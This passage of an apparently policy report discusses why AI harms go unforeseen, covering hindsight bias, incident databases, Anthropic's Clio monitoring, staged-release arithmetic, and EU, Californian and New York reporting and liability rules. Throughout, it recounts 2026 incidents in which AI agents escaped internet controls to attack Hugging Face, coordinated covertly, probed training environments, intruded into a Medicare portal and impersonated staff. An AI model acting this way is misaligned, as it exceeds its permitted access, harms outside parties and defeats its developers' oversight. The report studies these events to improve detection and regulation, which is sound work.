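The attack on Hugging Face falls under different headings at different times. The escape itself was a misjudged risk, because OpenAI had controls partly meant to prevent unauthorised use of the internet and trusted them too much. In early May, cooperation between separate agents that had found each other was probably an unlisted risk. Later that month a team saw it happen, so the risk was no longer unlisted, but the news did not reach everyone who needed it. Between 11 and 20 July, the attack was an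 unnoticed occurrence for OpenAI, although Hugging Face was already responding to it.

The Medicare case went unnoticed for 54 days. It is less clear whether anybody had listed the risk. An entry such as "agents may break out during a hacking test" would have led a tester to watch the hacking tests, but this agent was looking up what a government spends on medicines. The German wiki was probably a misjudged risk. If the researchers are right about June, OpenAI knew what had happened and did not think it important enough to announce.

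The uploaded images are among the better candidates for a risk that no one had listed in advance. Any privacy specialist would have listed leaks of personal data, but few would have thought that an agent in training might upload a stranger's photograph to a hosting site. Calculator hacking is a clearer example, because OpenAI was not tracking it when it released GPT-5.1.

It seems that people had foreseen the kind of harm involved in most of these cases, but that developers misjudged how likely it was or learned of it too late. If this is generally true, better estimates of likelihood and faster detection would do more good than longer lists of hazards.

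This conclusion calls for caution because it depends heavily on how broadly a kind of harm is defined. The prediction that "agents will cheat on tests" covers the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not have prompted anyone to warn Hugging Face. The people who foresaw a harm may also not be the ones who assessed the system. For example, one OpenAI team saw the message board, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it.

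The way people find these cases is probably a bigger problem. Someone searching millions of records has to choose what to look for, and usually chooses known types of harm. After an agent has broken into one company, for example, investigators search for other break-ins. Such searches are less likely to find harms that nobody has thought of, so the known cases would mostly be of familiar kinds even if unfamiliar ones were common.

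### How obvious it looks afterwards

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). This is a reason to be cautious about the timeline of the Hugging Face attack, which makes OpenAI look careless because every entry seems to point to the next.

Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of them knew about, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about a third on average. Others read the same account with a sentence added saying that the British had won, and they gave it more than half. Further groups read that the war had ended in one of the other ways, and they too tended to find the outcome they had read about more likely,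 even though it had not happened.

In another experiment, Fischhoff told people the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still gave it a higher probability than people who had not been told. This effect, called hindsight bias, persists even when people try to ignore the outcome.

Anyone who judges the decision of 27 June is in the same position as those readers. The alert was about agents probing a network during a hacking test, which is close to what such agents are supposed to do. If the staff had received 300 alerts like this one in the spring and 299 had turned out to be harmless, letting the test continue would have been a reasonable decision that turned out badly. If there had been only three such alerts, the decision would be much harder to defend.

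Some testers thought an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off before its release. OpenAI wrote afterwards that they had been hinting at something important, and it promised to block releases over such doubts even when the metrics look good. But testers may have doubts about many updates. If they had doubts about ten updates and only one turned out badly, this rule would have prevented one bad release and delayed nine good ones. That might still be worthwhile, but the bad release alone isn't enough to judge.

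Some problems, however, can be recognised without hindsight. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet where the company had not allowed it. This broke an existing rule, so the team could have recognised that something was wrong without knowing what would happen to Hugging Face in July. OpenAI describes this slightly differently in two documents published on the same day. The technical report states that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post uses "should have".

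Hindsight bias is another reason to count a risk as foreseen only if documents from before the event describe it. The Model Spec's warning about sycophancy and METR's collection of incidents both meet this standard.

### Why surprises cannot give a success rate

Even a fair reading of these cases would not show how often risk assessment works, because they are all failures. Suppose one developer assesses 1,000 risks and gets ten wrong, while another assesses 20 and also gets ten wrong. Their error rates are 1 per cent and 50 per cent, but a collection of famous failures would make them look equally bad.

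Successful assessments are much harder to see. If a tester finds a dangerous flaw and an engineer fixes it before release, no customer complains and no journalist writes about it. The developer may not know whether the fix prevented any harm, because the harm might never have happened anyway.

The same problem affects conclusions about causes. Favourable user data preceded the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it presumably preceded many harmless updates too. To learn whether favourable data is a bad guide, someone would have to compare harmful updates with harmless ones.

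The agent cases of 2026 also provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated cases would, because most of them happened at one company within a few months. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the training environment and to communicate without permission both became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Several of the incidents may share causes of this sort. If so, counting them separately exaggerates how often assessments fail.

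The reviews of past records could eventually provide a failure rate, because they cover activity that nobody selected for being surprising. But calculating a rate also requires the total number of cases. If agents uploaded 53 user images, that is about one in 190 if they handled 10,000 images, but about one in 1.9 million if they handled 100 million. Williams and colleagues' study of deployment simulation is less dramatic but more useful in this respect, because it gives rates and includes the forecasts that went wrong.

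## Watching deployed systems and releasing them in stages

Some of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 were discovered weeks or months late, when staff searched old records or outsiders found traces online. A developer that expects such surprises can try to detect them sooner, and can limit the number of users until it has more experience with the system. Neither approach requires anyone to predict the harm, but someone has to notice it when it happens.

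### What incident databases collect

Anyone can send a news article, a court filing or another public account to the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative runs. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one, and they number each new incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported a total of over 750 incidents. By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers had reached at least 1,828.

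The editors accept alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. For example, Uber's self-driving cars running red lights count as a near harm. Analysts have sorted some incidents by type of harm and by technical cause. They mark each cause as known or only likely, because news reports rarely explain how a system worked.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) leaves most of this work to software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes roughly these steps:

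1. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day have something to do with AI.
2. A small language model discards the events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
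4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the severity, and checks whether the event is already in the monitor.

In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Part of the difference comes from what the monitor counts as a hazard. Five of nine entries dated 2 December were warnings from public figures or institutions, including one by Elon Musk that AI could lead to human extinction. Such warnings may be worth recording, but they don't report anything an AI system did.

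The total can also go down. The OECD gave a total of about 17,629 when the monitor's newest entry was from 14 September 2026, and about 17,048 when the newest was from 16 September. The OECD has been reclassifying older entries with its current method, which may explain the drop.

### Why the counts do not give a rate

Suppose people use AI systems *N* times a year, a fraction *h* of uses cause harm, and a fraction *q* of the harmful events end up in a database. The number of new entries is then

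*R* = *N* × *h* × *q*.

The database shows only *R*. Very different situations can produce the same 100 entries:

| Uses a year | Harmful events per million uses | Share of events recorded | New entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 100 billion | 1 | 0.1% | 100 |

Trends in incident counts have the same problem. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that the AI Incident Database's annual count rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. If people's use of AI doubled each year and the share of harms recorded stayed the same, harm per use fell by a quarter each year. If that share rose because journalists became more interested in AI, harm per use fell by more.

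The share of incidents recorded depends partly on where editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 new incidents for May to July 2026, up from 108 in his roundup for November to January and 101 in the one for August to October. At least 15 of the 148 come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. He explains that reports of manipulated videos around an election there led him to search the local press and then work backward. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

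The entries also differ greatly in scale. One of the 148 covers Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Another covers scammers who reportedly used fake pictures of a missing dog to ask its owners for a vet's fee. Each counts as one incident, as does the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped to wrongly accuse many families of fraud. Paeth and colleagues find it hard to say when that scandal started or ended.

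Some harms are easier to see than others. About half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, voices or video, according to MIT, which used a language model to classify the whole database. An actor's agent will notice a fake photograph of the actor, but a patient who gets slightly wrong advice about a medicine may never connect it with feeling ill a month later, so it may never be reported.

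One entry added in 2026 concerns an alleged wrongful arrest in June 2021. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* include a chart of the time from each incident to its first published report. This is probably the closest public measure of how long incidents take to be detected, though it also leaves out incidents that are still unreported.

The databases are much better at showing that something can happen. A single well-documented case is enough to put a hazard on a developer's list. A dated public entry also makes it harder for the next company to claim that nobody could have known.

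### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

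The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report unsafe events to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and alerts the people who can deal with them. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports the event within ten days, the aviation regulator generally does not impose a penalty.

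NASA has received well over a million reports, and some have led directly to repairs and changes of procedure, so the system is well supported as a way of finding hazards. Its overall effect on accidents is harder to establish. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but collision-warning equipment, better simulators and more reliable engines arrived over the same period, and there is no similar country without a reporting system to compare with. NASA also cautions that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because they are voluntary.

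Airlines also learn from accidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes aviation's approach as collective learning, based on detailed public records such as those of the US National Transportation Safety Board. Near misses provide further lessons because they are more common than crashes and everyone involved survives and can explain what happened.

A reporting system for AI could copy some of these arrangements. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes seven choices that designers of such a system face, including whether reporters are anonymous and how much harm triggers a report. An engineer at an AI company might well report an agent's attempted break-in if she could not be fired for it.

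Near misses are harder for the people involved to recognise with AI than in aviation. A pilot knows what the aircraft should have done and is frightened when it does something else. Someone who receives an invented legal citation from a chatbot and never uses it has also had a near miss, but probably doesn't know it. Many near misses with AI are visible only in the developer's own records, so the developer has to search for them.

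### Searching conversations without knowing what to look for

Developers commonly use classifiers, automatic checks for particular kinds of forbidden content. A classifier for weapon recipes won't find bad advice about medicines. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic built to show its staff what people were using its Claude models for, without a list of categories to start from. It works like this:

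1. **Summarise.** A language model reads each conversation in a large sample and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. It is told to leave out private details. For example, "the user asks for search keywords for a garden-shed shop" might replace a conversation of several pages. Software also records simple facts, such as the number of messages.
2. **Cluster.** Another model turns each summary into a long list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then forms groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns every summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
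3. **Label.** A model reads some of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
4. **Arrange.** The software puts the groups into larger groups, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad headings and work down through thousands of narrow ones. A map of the groups can be coloured by language, growth or how worrying the conversations seem.

To protect privacy, Clio also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any remaining group whose description contains private information. When Anthropic checked this process on 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the final output. But these protections are not mathematically guaranteed to work. An outside study, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), examines how someone could extract private information from the results.

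The system is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

Clio's developers tested the whole process on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, generated from 20 known topics. Clio put 94 per cent of them under the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a similar set about worrying topics, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84 per cent. People also read 200 real conversations and judged 96 per cent of Clio's summaries of them accurate.

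These results show that Clio sorts conversations well, but they give little evidence of whether it would bring a strange pattern to an analyst's attention if the pattern appeared in only 20 conversations. Each of the 20 topics in the test had nearly a thousand conversations, and the researchers supplied the topic headings for the final step.

Anthropic's experience with real users is more informative. Using Clio, Anthropic found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but viewing them together showed that they came from a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic removed. Staff also used Clio to find accounts reselling access to Claude.

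It also exposed mistakes by Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged harmless conversations about job applications and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. They flagged only 31 per cent of a group of conversations about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

Tamkin and colleagues present Clio as a way to discover "unknown unknowns", and Anthropic ran it for that purpose after letting Claude operate a computer in October 2024, and before that year's US elections. Most of the published discoveries were unnoticed cases of known kinds of misuse, such as spam, resold accounts and explicit text. Finding these cases is still valuable, and a company might have reasons not to publish stranger discoveries.

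For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can also trace results to individual accounts, so the privacy test above doesn't cover these runs. Switching off the limits helps Clio find smaller groups, but Tamkin and colleagues say Clio still isn't useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. If a harmful event occurs once in a million conversations, a sample of 100,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of containing one, and even then one conversation isn't enough to form a pattern.

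The question in the first step also limits what Clio can find. If the question is about what users wanted, Clio will file a conversation about adding up holiday costs under travel planning, whether or not the model pretended to search the web. In 2026, OpenAI audited real conversations with GPT-5.4 for misbehaviour by the model, which is a better way to find problems like calculator hacking. Both methods miss harm that happens outside the conversation.

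Monitoring now covers the work of agents as well as conversations, and a model may check both an agent's reasoning and its actions. However, MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that OpenAI was not running such monitors during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### Reports from outside the company

In late October 2026, AI agents contacted staff at the research organisation Epoch AI and interacted with its website. According to the AI Incident Database, they tried to exploit the site and impersonated staff. Another company, Trajectory Labs, was running the agents in tests. Epoch published an account of three events in mid-November, but did not name the models because it hadn't independently verified which ones were involved.

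Outsiders often see what an AI system did but can't tell which system it was or why it acted that way. The developer or operator may have records that would show this, but Paeth and colleagues point out that those records may be incomplete or may have been destroyed.

Computer security has an established way of handling outside reports of flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. A public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, assigns the flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same one. The AI Incident Database was partly modelled on this catalogue.

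Flaws in AI models are harder to report in this way. A prompt that produces a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts may seem harmless to an employee who tries it three times. A useful report therefore needs the exact prompt, the model's version and settings, and the number of attempts and failures. If the developer has since updated the model, it may be impossible to repeat the test.

The access a researcher needs depends on the flaw. An ordinary account is enough to show that a chatbot gives bad advice about medicines. To measure how often it does this, the researcher needs thousands of attempts on a version that doesn't change. To find out whether real patients received the advice, someone has to search production traffic. Outsiders normally can't see that traffic, but they could ask the developer to run the search and publish the number.

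Researchers also need permission to test models, because their hundreds of forbidden prompts can be hard for an automatic monitor to distinguish from a criminal's, and the developer might close their accounts. A written promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith would reduce that risk. Developers could also share reports of flaws with other companies whose models may be affected.

### How many events come before a response

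The following example and its numbers were invented for this report. Suppose a chatbot causes one harmful event per million conversations. Each event has a probability *q* of being reported, and the developer acts after *k* reports of the same problem. On average, *k*/*q* events will happen before the *k*th report arrives.

If one event in 100 leads to a report and the developer waits for five reports, about 500 events (5/0.01) will happen first. This number doesn't depend on how many people use the chatbot, although a larger user base will reach it faster.

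The developer then needs some time to respond, during which more events happen. With *r* harmful events per conversation, *N* conversations a day and a response time of *L* days, the total is about

*k*/*q* + *r* × *N* × *L*.

For a response time of three days, this gives:

| Conversations a day | Days until the fifth report | Events by then | Events during the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
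| 1 million | 500 | 500 | 3 | 503 |
| 10 million | 50 | 500 | 30 | 530 |
| 100 million | 5 | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| 1 billion | half a day | 500 | 3,000 | 3,500 |

These figures are averages, and chance alone would often move the 500 up or down by a couple of hundred. They also depend on people reporting at once, the rate of harm staying the same, and someone recognising the five reports as one problem. The alerts before the Hugging Face attack show that this last condition can fail.

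At a billion conversations a day, most of the harm happens while the developer is responding. If it could withdraw the chatbot in three hours instead of three days, the total would fall from 3,500 to 625. At a million a day, a faster response would hardly matter, and the developer should try to get more reports.

Better monitoring raises *q*, and a detailed report from an outside researcher may persuade the developer to act without waiting for four more reports. Suppose monitoring catches half of all events and the developer acts on the first one caught. At a million conversations a day, only about five events would happen, over five days. At a billion a day, there would still be about 3,000, because the developer would still take three days to respond.

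### What a staged release can achieve

In a staged release, the developer gives a system to a few users first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Zanotti and colleagues would class this as reducing exposure. They compare risk from technology to the risk from a damaged bridge, which the authorities can reduce by closing the bridge before it is repaired. A staged release is like opening the bridge to a few cars at a time. It is also one form of the deliberate experiment that van de Poel recommends.

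A self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, shows how well monitoring and staged release can work. On 9 November 2026, the first day of a passenger trial, the bus swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. The city suspended the service the same day, pending an investigation into the cause. Authorities in the Chinese city of Zhuzhou also suspended a robotaxi service after one of its cars struck two pedestrians in December 2025.

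In the model, *q* is close to 1 for a bus that hits a wall with passengers and a safety officer on board, and the city acted on the first report. Chatbot harms are less likely to be reported. Suppose the developer from the table limits its chatbot to a million conversations a day for a month. About 30 harmful events will happen, but the developer should expect only 0.3 reports. The chance of receiving five is about 1 in 60,000, so the developer will almost certainly conclude that the trial went well and open the chatbot to everyone.

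A small first stage is therefore most useful if the developer monitors it much more closely than it could monitor the full release. Cost need not prevent this, since at Clio's 2024 prices, processing every conversation would cost about $490 a day for a million daily conversations and $490,000 a day for a billion. The developer also has to decide in advance how long the stage will last and what would stop the release, because a month with no detected problems is weak evidence of safety if the monitoring could have missed 30 events.

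Some harms, like the flood of wrong answers on Stack Overflow, hardly appear in a small trial, however carefully the developer watches. Harm from interactions between agents may grow faster than the number of agents, because the number of possible pairs does. A million agents can form about 500 billion pairs, so a trial with a thousand agents, which can form about 500,000, would include only about a millionth of them.

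The first users may also be unrepresentative. Companies that volunteer for early access probably have more technical staff than those that come later, and the early users may not include any of the people most likely to take a chatbot's bad advice. A developer can partly correct for this by releasing the system first to a random sample of ordinary customers.

Releasing a system slowly has drawbacks. In the model, about 500 events happen before the fifth report at any scale, so the main effect of a small release without better monitoring is to delay discovery by more than a year. A slow release also delays any benefits from the system. If Waymo's taxis are as safe as their record suggests, keeping them off the road for longer would have meant more injuries. That argument is weaker for a system whose benefits are small or unproven.

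The model also assumes that the developer can stop the system. Once a developer has published an AI model's weights, the internal numbers needed to run it, people will keep copies, and the developer cannot end the harm however quickly it responds. It can still publish in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November, starting with the smallest. It could not undo any of these releases, but it had some experience with a weaker model before releasing each larger one. Today a developer could first offer a model only on its own computers, though it would learn little about what people might do after removing the safeguards.

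Even perfect detection comes too late for a harm that nobody can undo, so the developer would have to learn from near misses. Suppose that near misses are 1,000 times as common as the disaster. If people report one near miss in 100 and the developer acts after five reports, there is still about a 38 per cent chance that the disaster comes first. If monitoring catches half of the near misses and the developer acts on the first report, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent, provided it can act immediately. Both figures depend on the disaster having common, recognisable near misses, which may not be true of a risk nobody has listed.

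## What the law asks about risks that could not be foreseen

Developers mostly decide for themselves how slowly to release a system and how closely to watch it afterwards. Legislators can limit these choices by requiring developers to look for risks before release or report harm after it. Courts can also make a developer pay when its product hurts someone. If nobody foresaw the harm, liability rules determine whether the developer or the victim bears the cost.

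### Known and reasonably foreseeable risks

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places many of its duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applications. Providers have to manage risks throughout a system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the current text, which has roughly these steps:

1. Identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
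2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of the intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that show up in data gathered after the system goes on sale.
4. Adopt measures against the risks identified in step 1.

Suppose a provider of software that ranks job applicants knows that such systems have discriminated against women, and can foresee that applicants will hide instructions to the model in their CVs. After a year of sales, the provider finds from its data that the software gives low ranks to CVs written with a program that many blind people use. Step 3 covers this discovery. Step 4 mentions only the risks from step 1, but the problem is now a known risk, so it belongs in step 1 when the provider repeats the process.

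Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, examined the 2021 draft of this article, which referred to "known and foreseeable" risks without defining either word. He proposed calling a risk known if the harm has already occurred or is certain to occur. Under his definition, a provider could not claim to be unaware of a case it could have found with reasonable effort, for instance in an incident database. A risk would be foreseeable if the harm has not yet occurred but people can already identify it.

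It is harder to say how long a provider must keep looking for risks. Schuett wanted providers to know when they may stop, but he did not want them to escape responsibility for serious harm by calling it unforeseeable. His rule of thumb was that providers should put more effort into foreseeing risks with a greater potential impact. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* similarly proposes matching the Act's requirements to how severe and uncertain the risks are.

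Schuett's rule is difficult to apply to a risk the provider hasn't identified, because the provider can't know its impact. The provider could instead decide how long to search for risks based on the worst harm the system might plausibly cause. Software that controls valves in a chemical plant would then warrant a longer search than software that ranks CVs, whatever risks had already been identified for each.

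In the final Act, legislators added "reasonably" before "foreseeable" and defined risk by probability and severity, as ISO/IEC does. They still did not define "known" or "foreseeable". They kept the step on misuse, which the French and Czech presidencies of the EU Council had proposed deleting, but accepted the presidencies' suggestion to limit Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

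That limit could exclude some of the risks that appear only when a whole society uses a system. If every large employer in a town buys the same software to rank applicants, someone it ranks low may be unable to find work anywhere. The provider can hardly prevent this by redesigning its product.

Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance. This testing helps more with risks that providers have misjudged than with risks they have not listed.

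None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A provider that starts selling its software before the relevant date can generally keep selling it without meeting Article 9 until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

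### Reports after release

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider normally has at most 15 days to report, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

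These limits run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The duty therefore covers incidents found late, but does little to make providers find them sooner. For example, OpenAI found its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal after 54 days. If a 15-day limit of this kind had applied, a report on the 69th day would still have been on time. The monitoring duty in Article 72 matters because a provider that never looks for incidents may never become aware of them.

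The threshold for reporting is also open to interpretation. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about how to decide whether an incident is serious.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, but under the Omnibus, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until the end of 2027. It is therefore doubtful that any provider has to report under Article 73 in December 2026.

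### Searching beyond a fixed list

General-purpose models have their own chapter in the Act. Article 55 applies to the most capable of them, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. It has been in force since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The Article, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to test their models, including with adversarial tests, and to report serious incidents without undue delay.

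According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, the definition of a systemic risk includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, security, rights or society.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Providers that sign it always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They also agree to search for others:

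1. They list risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They draw on what they know about the model and similar ones, including incidents and near misses.
2. They examine the nature and sources of each risk, such as the model's abilities, its tendencies and the way people will use it.
3. They decide which of these risks are systemic, and write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm.

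Signatories also agree to carry out open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. Of the rules discussed here, this comes closest to requiring a search for unlisted risks. But the five headings in step 1 are very broad, and the provider does most of the searching itself. An official reading the provider's list can more easily check the reasoning about each risk than notice which risks are missing.

### California, New York and events inside a laboratory

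California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute, in certain ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage.

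Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. There are four kinds of incident:

- someone accesses, alters or steals the model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
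- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to resemble California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

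| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Time to report, once the developer knows | Events inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Formally, but perhaps with nothing to apply to | 2 to 15 days | Generally not before the system is on the market |
| EU, Article 55 | Yes | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Some, if the model is or will be on the market |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Yes, if they fit one of the four kinds |
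| New York, RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Yes, under a similar definition |

All four would cover an event discovered months later, provided it was serious enough. They differ more in how they treat laboratories. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, Article 55 covers systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also mentions models that a company uses internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

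California's law has no such exclusion. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and regularly send the state a summary. But most of the agent incidents of 2026 would probably fall below the law's threshold for reports. Nobody is known to have been killed or injured in the attack on Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that deception. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and lawyers could argue about whether the agents' behaviour showed a higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare intrusion would be even harder to fit into this category.

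A near miss can go unreported because it did too little damage, even if a report would have warned other developers. Legislators have a reason to set a high threshold for reporting, since an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one.

### Foreseeability in negligence

A person harmed by an AI system can sue its developer, and in many countries the usual claim is negligence. The claimant has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The harm must also be of a kind that a reasonable person in the developer's position could have foreseen.

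Whether a harm was foreseeable can decide who is liable, as it did in two cases about a fire in Sydney Harbour. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled oil, which drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The oil caught fire and the wharf burned. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, then a final court of appeal for Australia, held that the ship's operator was not liable to the wharf's owner. The operator could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but not that oil floating on water would burn. The owners of two other ships damaged in the fire then brought their own case with different evidence. On that evidence, the Privy Council decided that a competent engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire, and it held the operator liable.

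Courts also have to decide how broadly to describe the harm. In a Scottish case from 1963, a boy took a paraffin lamp that postal workers had left beside an open manhole. The lamp fell into the manhole and exploded, burning him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

Developers will seldom be able to say that an AI harm was unforeseeable if courts describe harms as broadly as "burns", but they often will be able to if courts describe them as narrowly as "an agent in training uploads a user's photograph to a hosting site". Deciding whether a risk register had really identified a risk raised the same difficulty of how broad the description should be.

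### A claim under the new product liability rules

Claimants in the EU can also use strict liability, under which they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. As under the earlier rules, manufacturers are not liable if they prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

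Suppose a company releases a health chatbot in March 2027. In May, a woman called Leila, who takes a blood thinner, asks it to plan her meals during a religious fast. It tells her to stop taking her tablets until the fast is over, and she has a stroke.

Leila has to prove that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The company may reply that her complaint is about information, which the directive does not treat as a product. Courts have yet to settle how that distinction applies to a chatbot. If Leila succeeds on these points, the company can raise the state-of-knowledge defence.

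The company might say that none of its testers had thought of fasting. That would not be enough, because the legal standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company knew. Pharmacists know that people who fast ask about their tablets, so a pharmacist on the test team could have typed in that question.

The company would have a better case if the chatbot gave the bad advice only once in 10 million such conversations. It could then argue that no practicable test would have found the defect. But an English court rejected a similar argument under the earlier rules, in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when no test could show which bags of blood were infected. The judge held that the defence was unavailable because the risk itself was already known. If EU courts take the same view, the defence might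 fail because it is already known that chatbots sometimes give dangerous medical advice.

On that reading, the defence would protect the company only if nobody could have discovered that kind of defect, and would never excuse a misjudged risk. Even then, Leila could argue that anyone can discover a defect in a chatbot by typing the right words. The company would answer that there are too many possible prompts to try them all, and a court would have to decide how much searching counts as possible.

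The defence also takes account of knowledge that becomes available while the product is still under the manufacturer's control. If two users in Spain had reported the same advice in April, the company could hardly argue in May that the defect had been impossible to discover, because it runs the chatbot and can update it. A company that had published a model for download and no longer controlled it would have a stronger case.

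The result might also depend on the country, because member states can keep existing laws that exclude the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the earlier directive. Only individuals can claim under the new directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need another legal basis for its claim.

### Rules or liability

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has an advantage if companies know more about their risks than regulators do. It also saves administrative costs, because courts get involved only after harm occurs. Regulation has an advantage if a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or if victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because they can't tell who harmed them. Shavell concluded that neither approach is always best and that it often makes sense to combine them.

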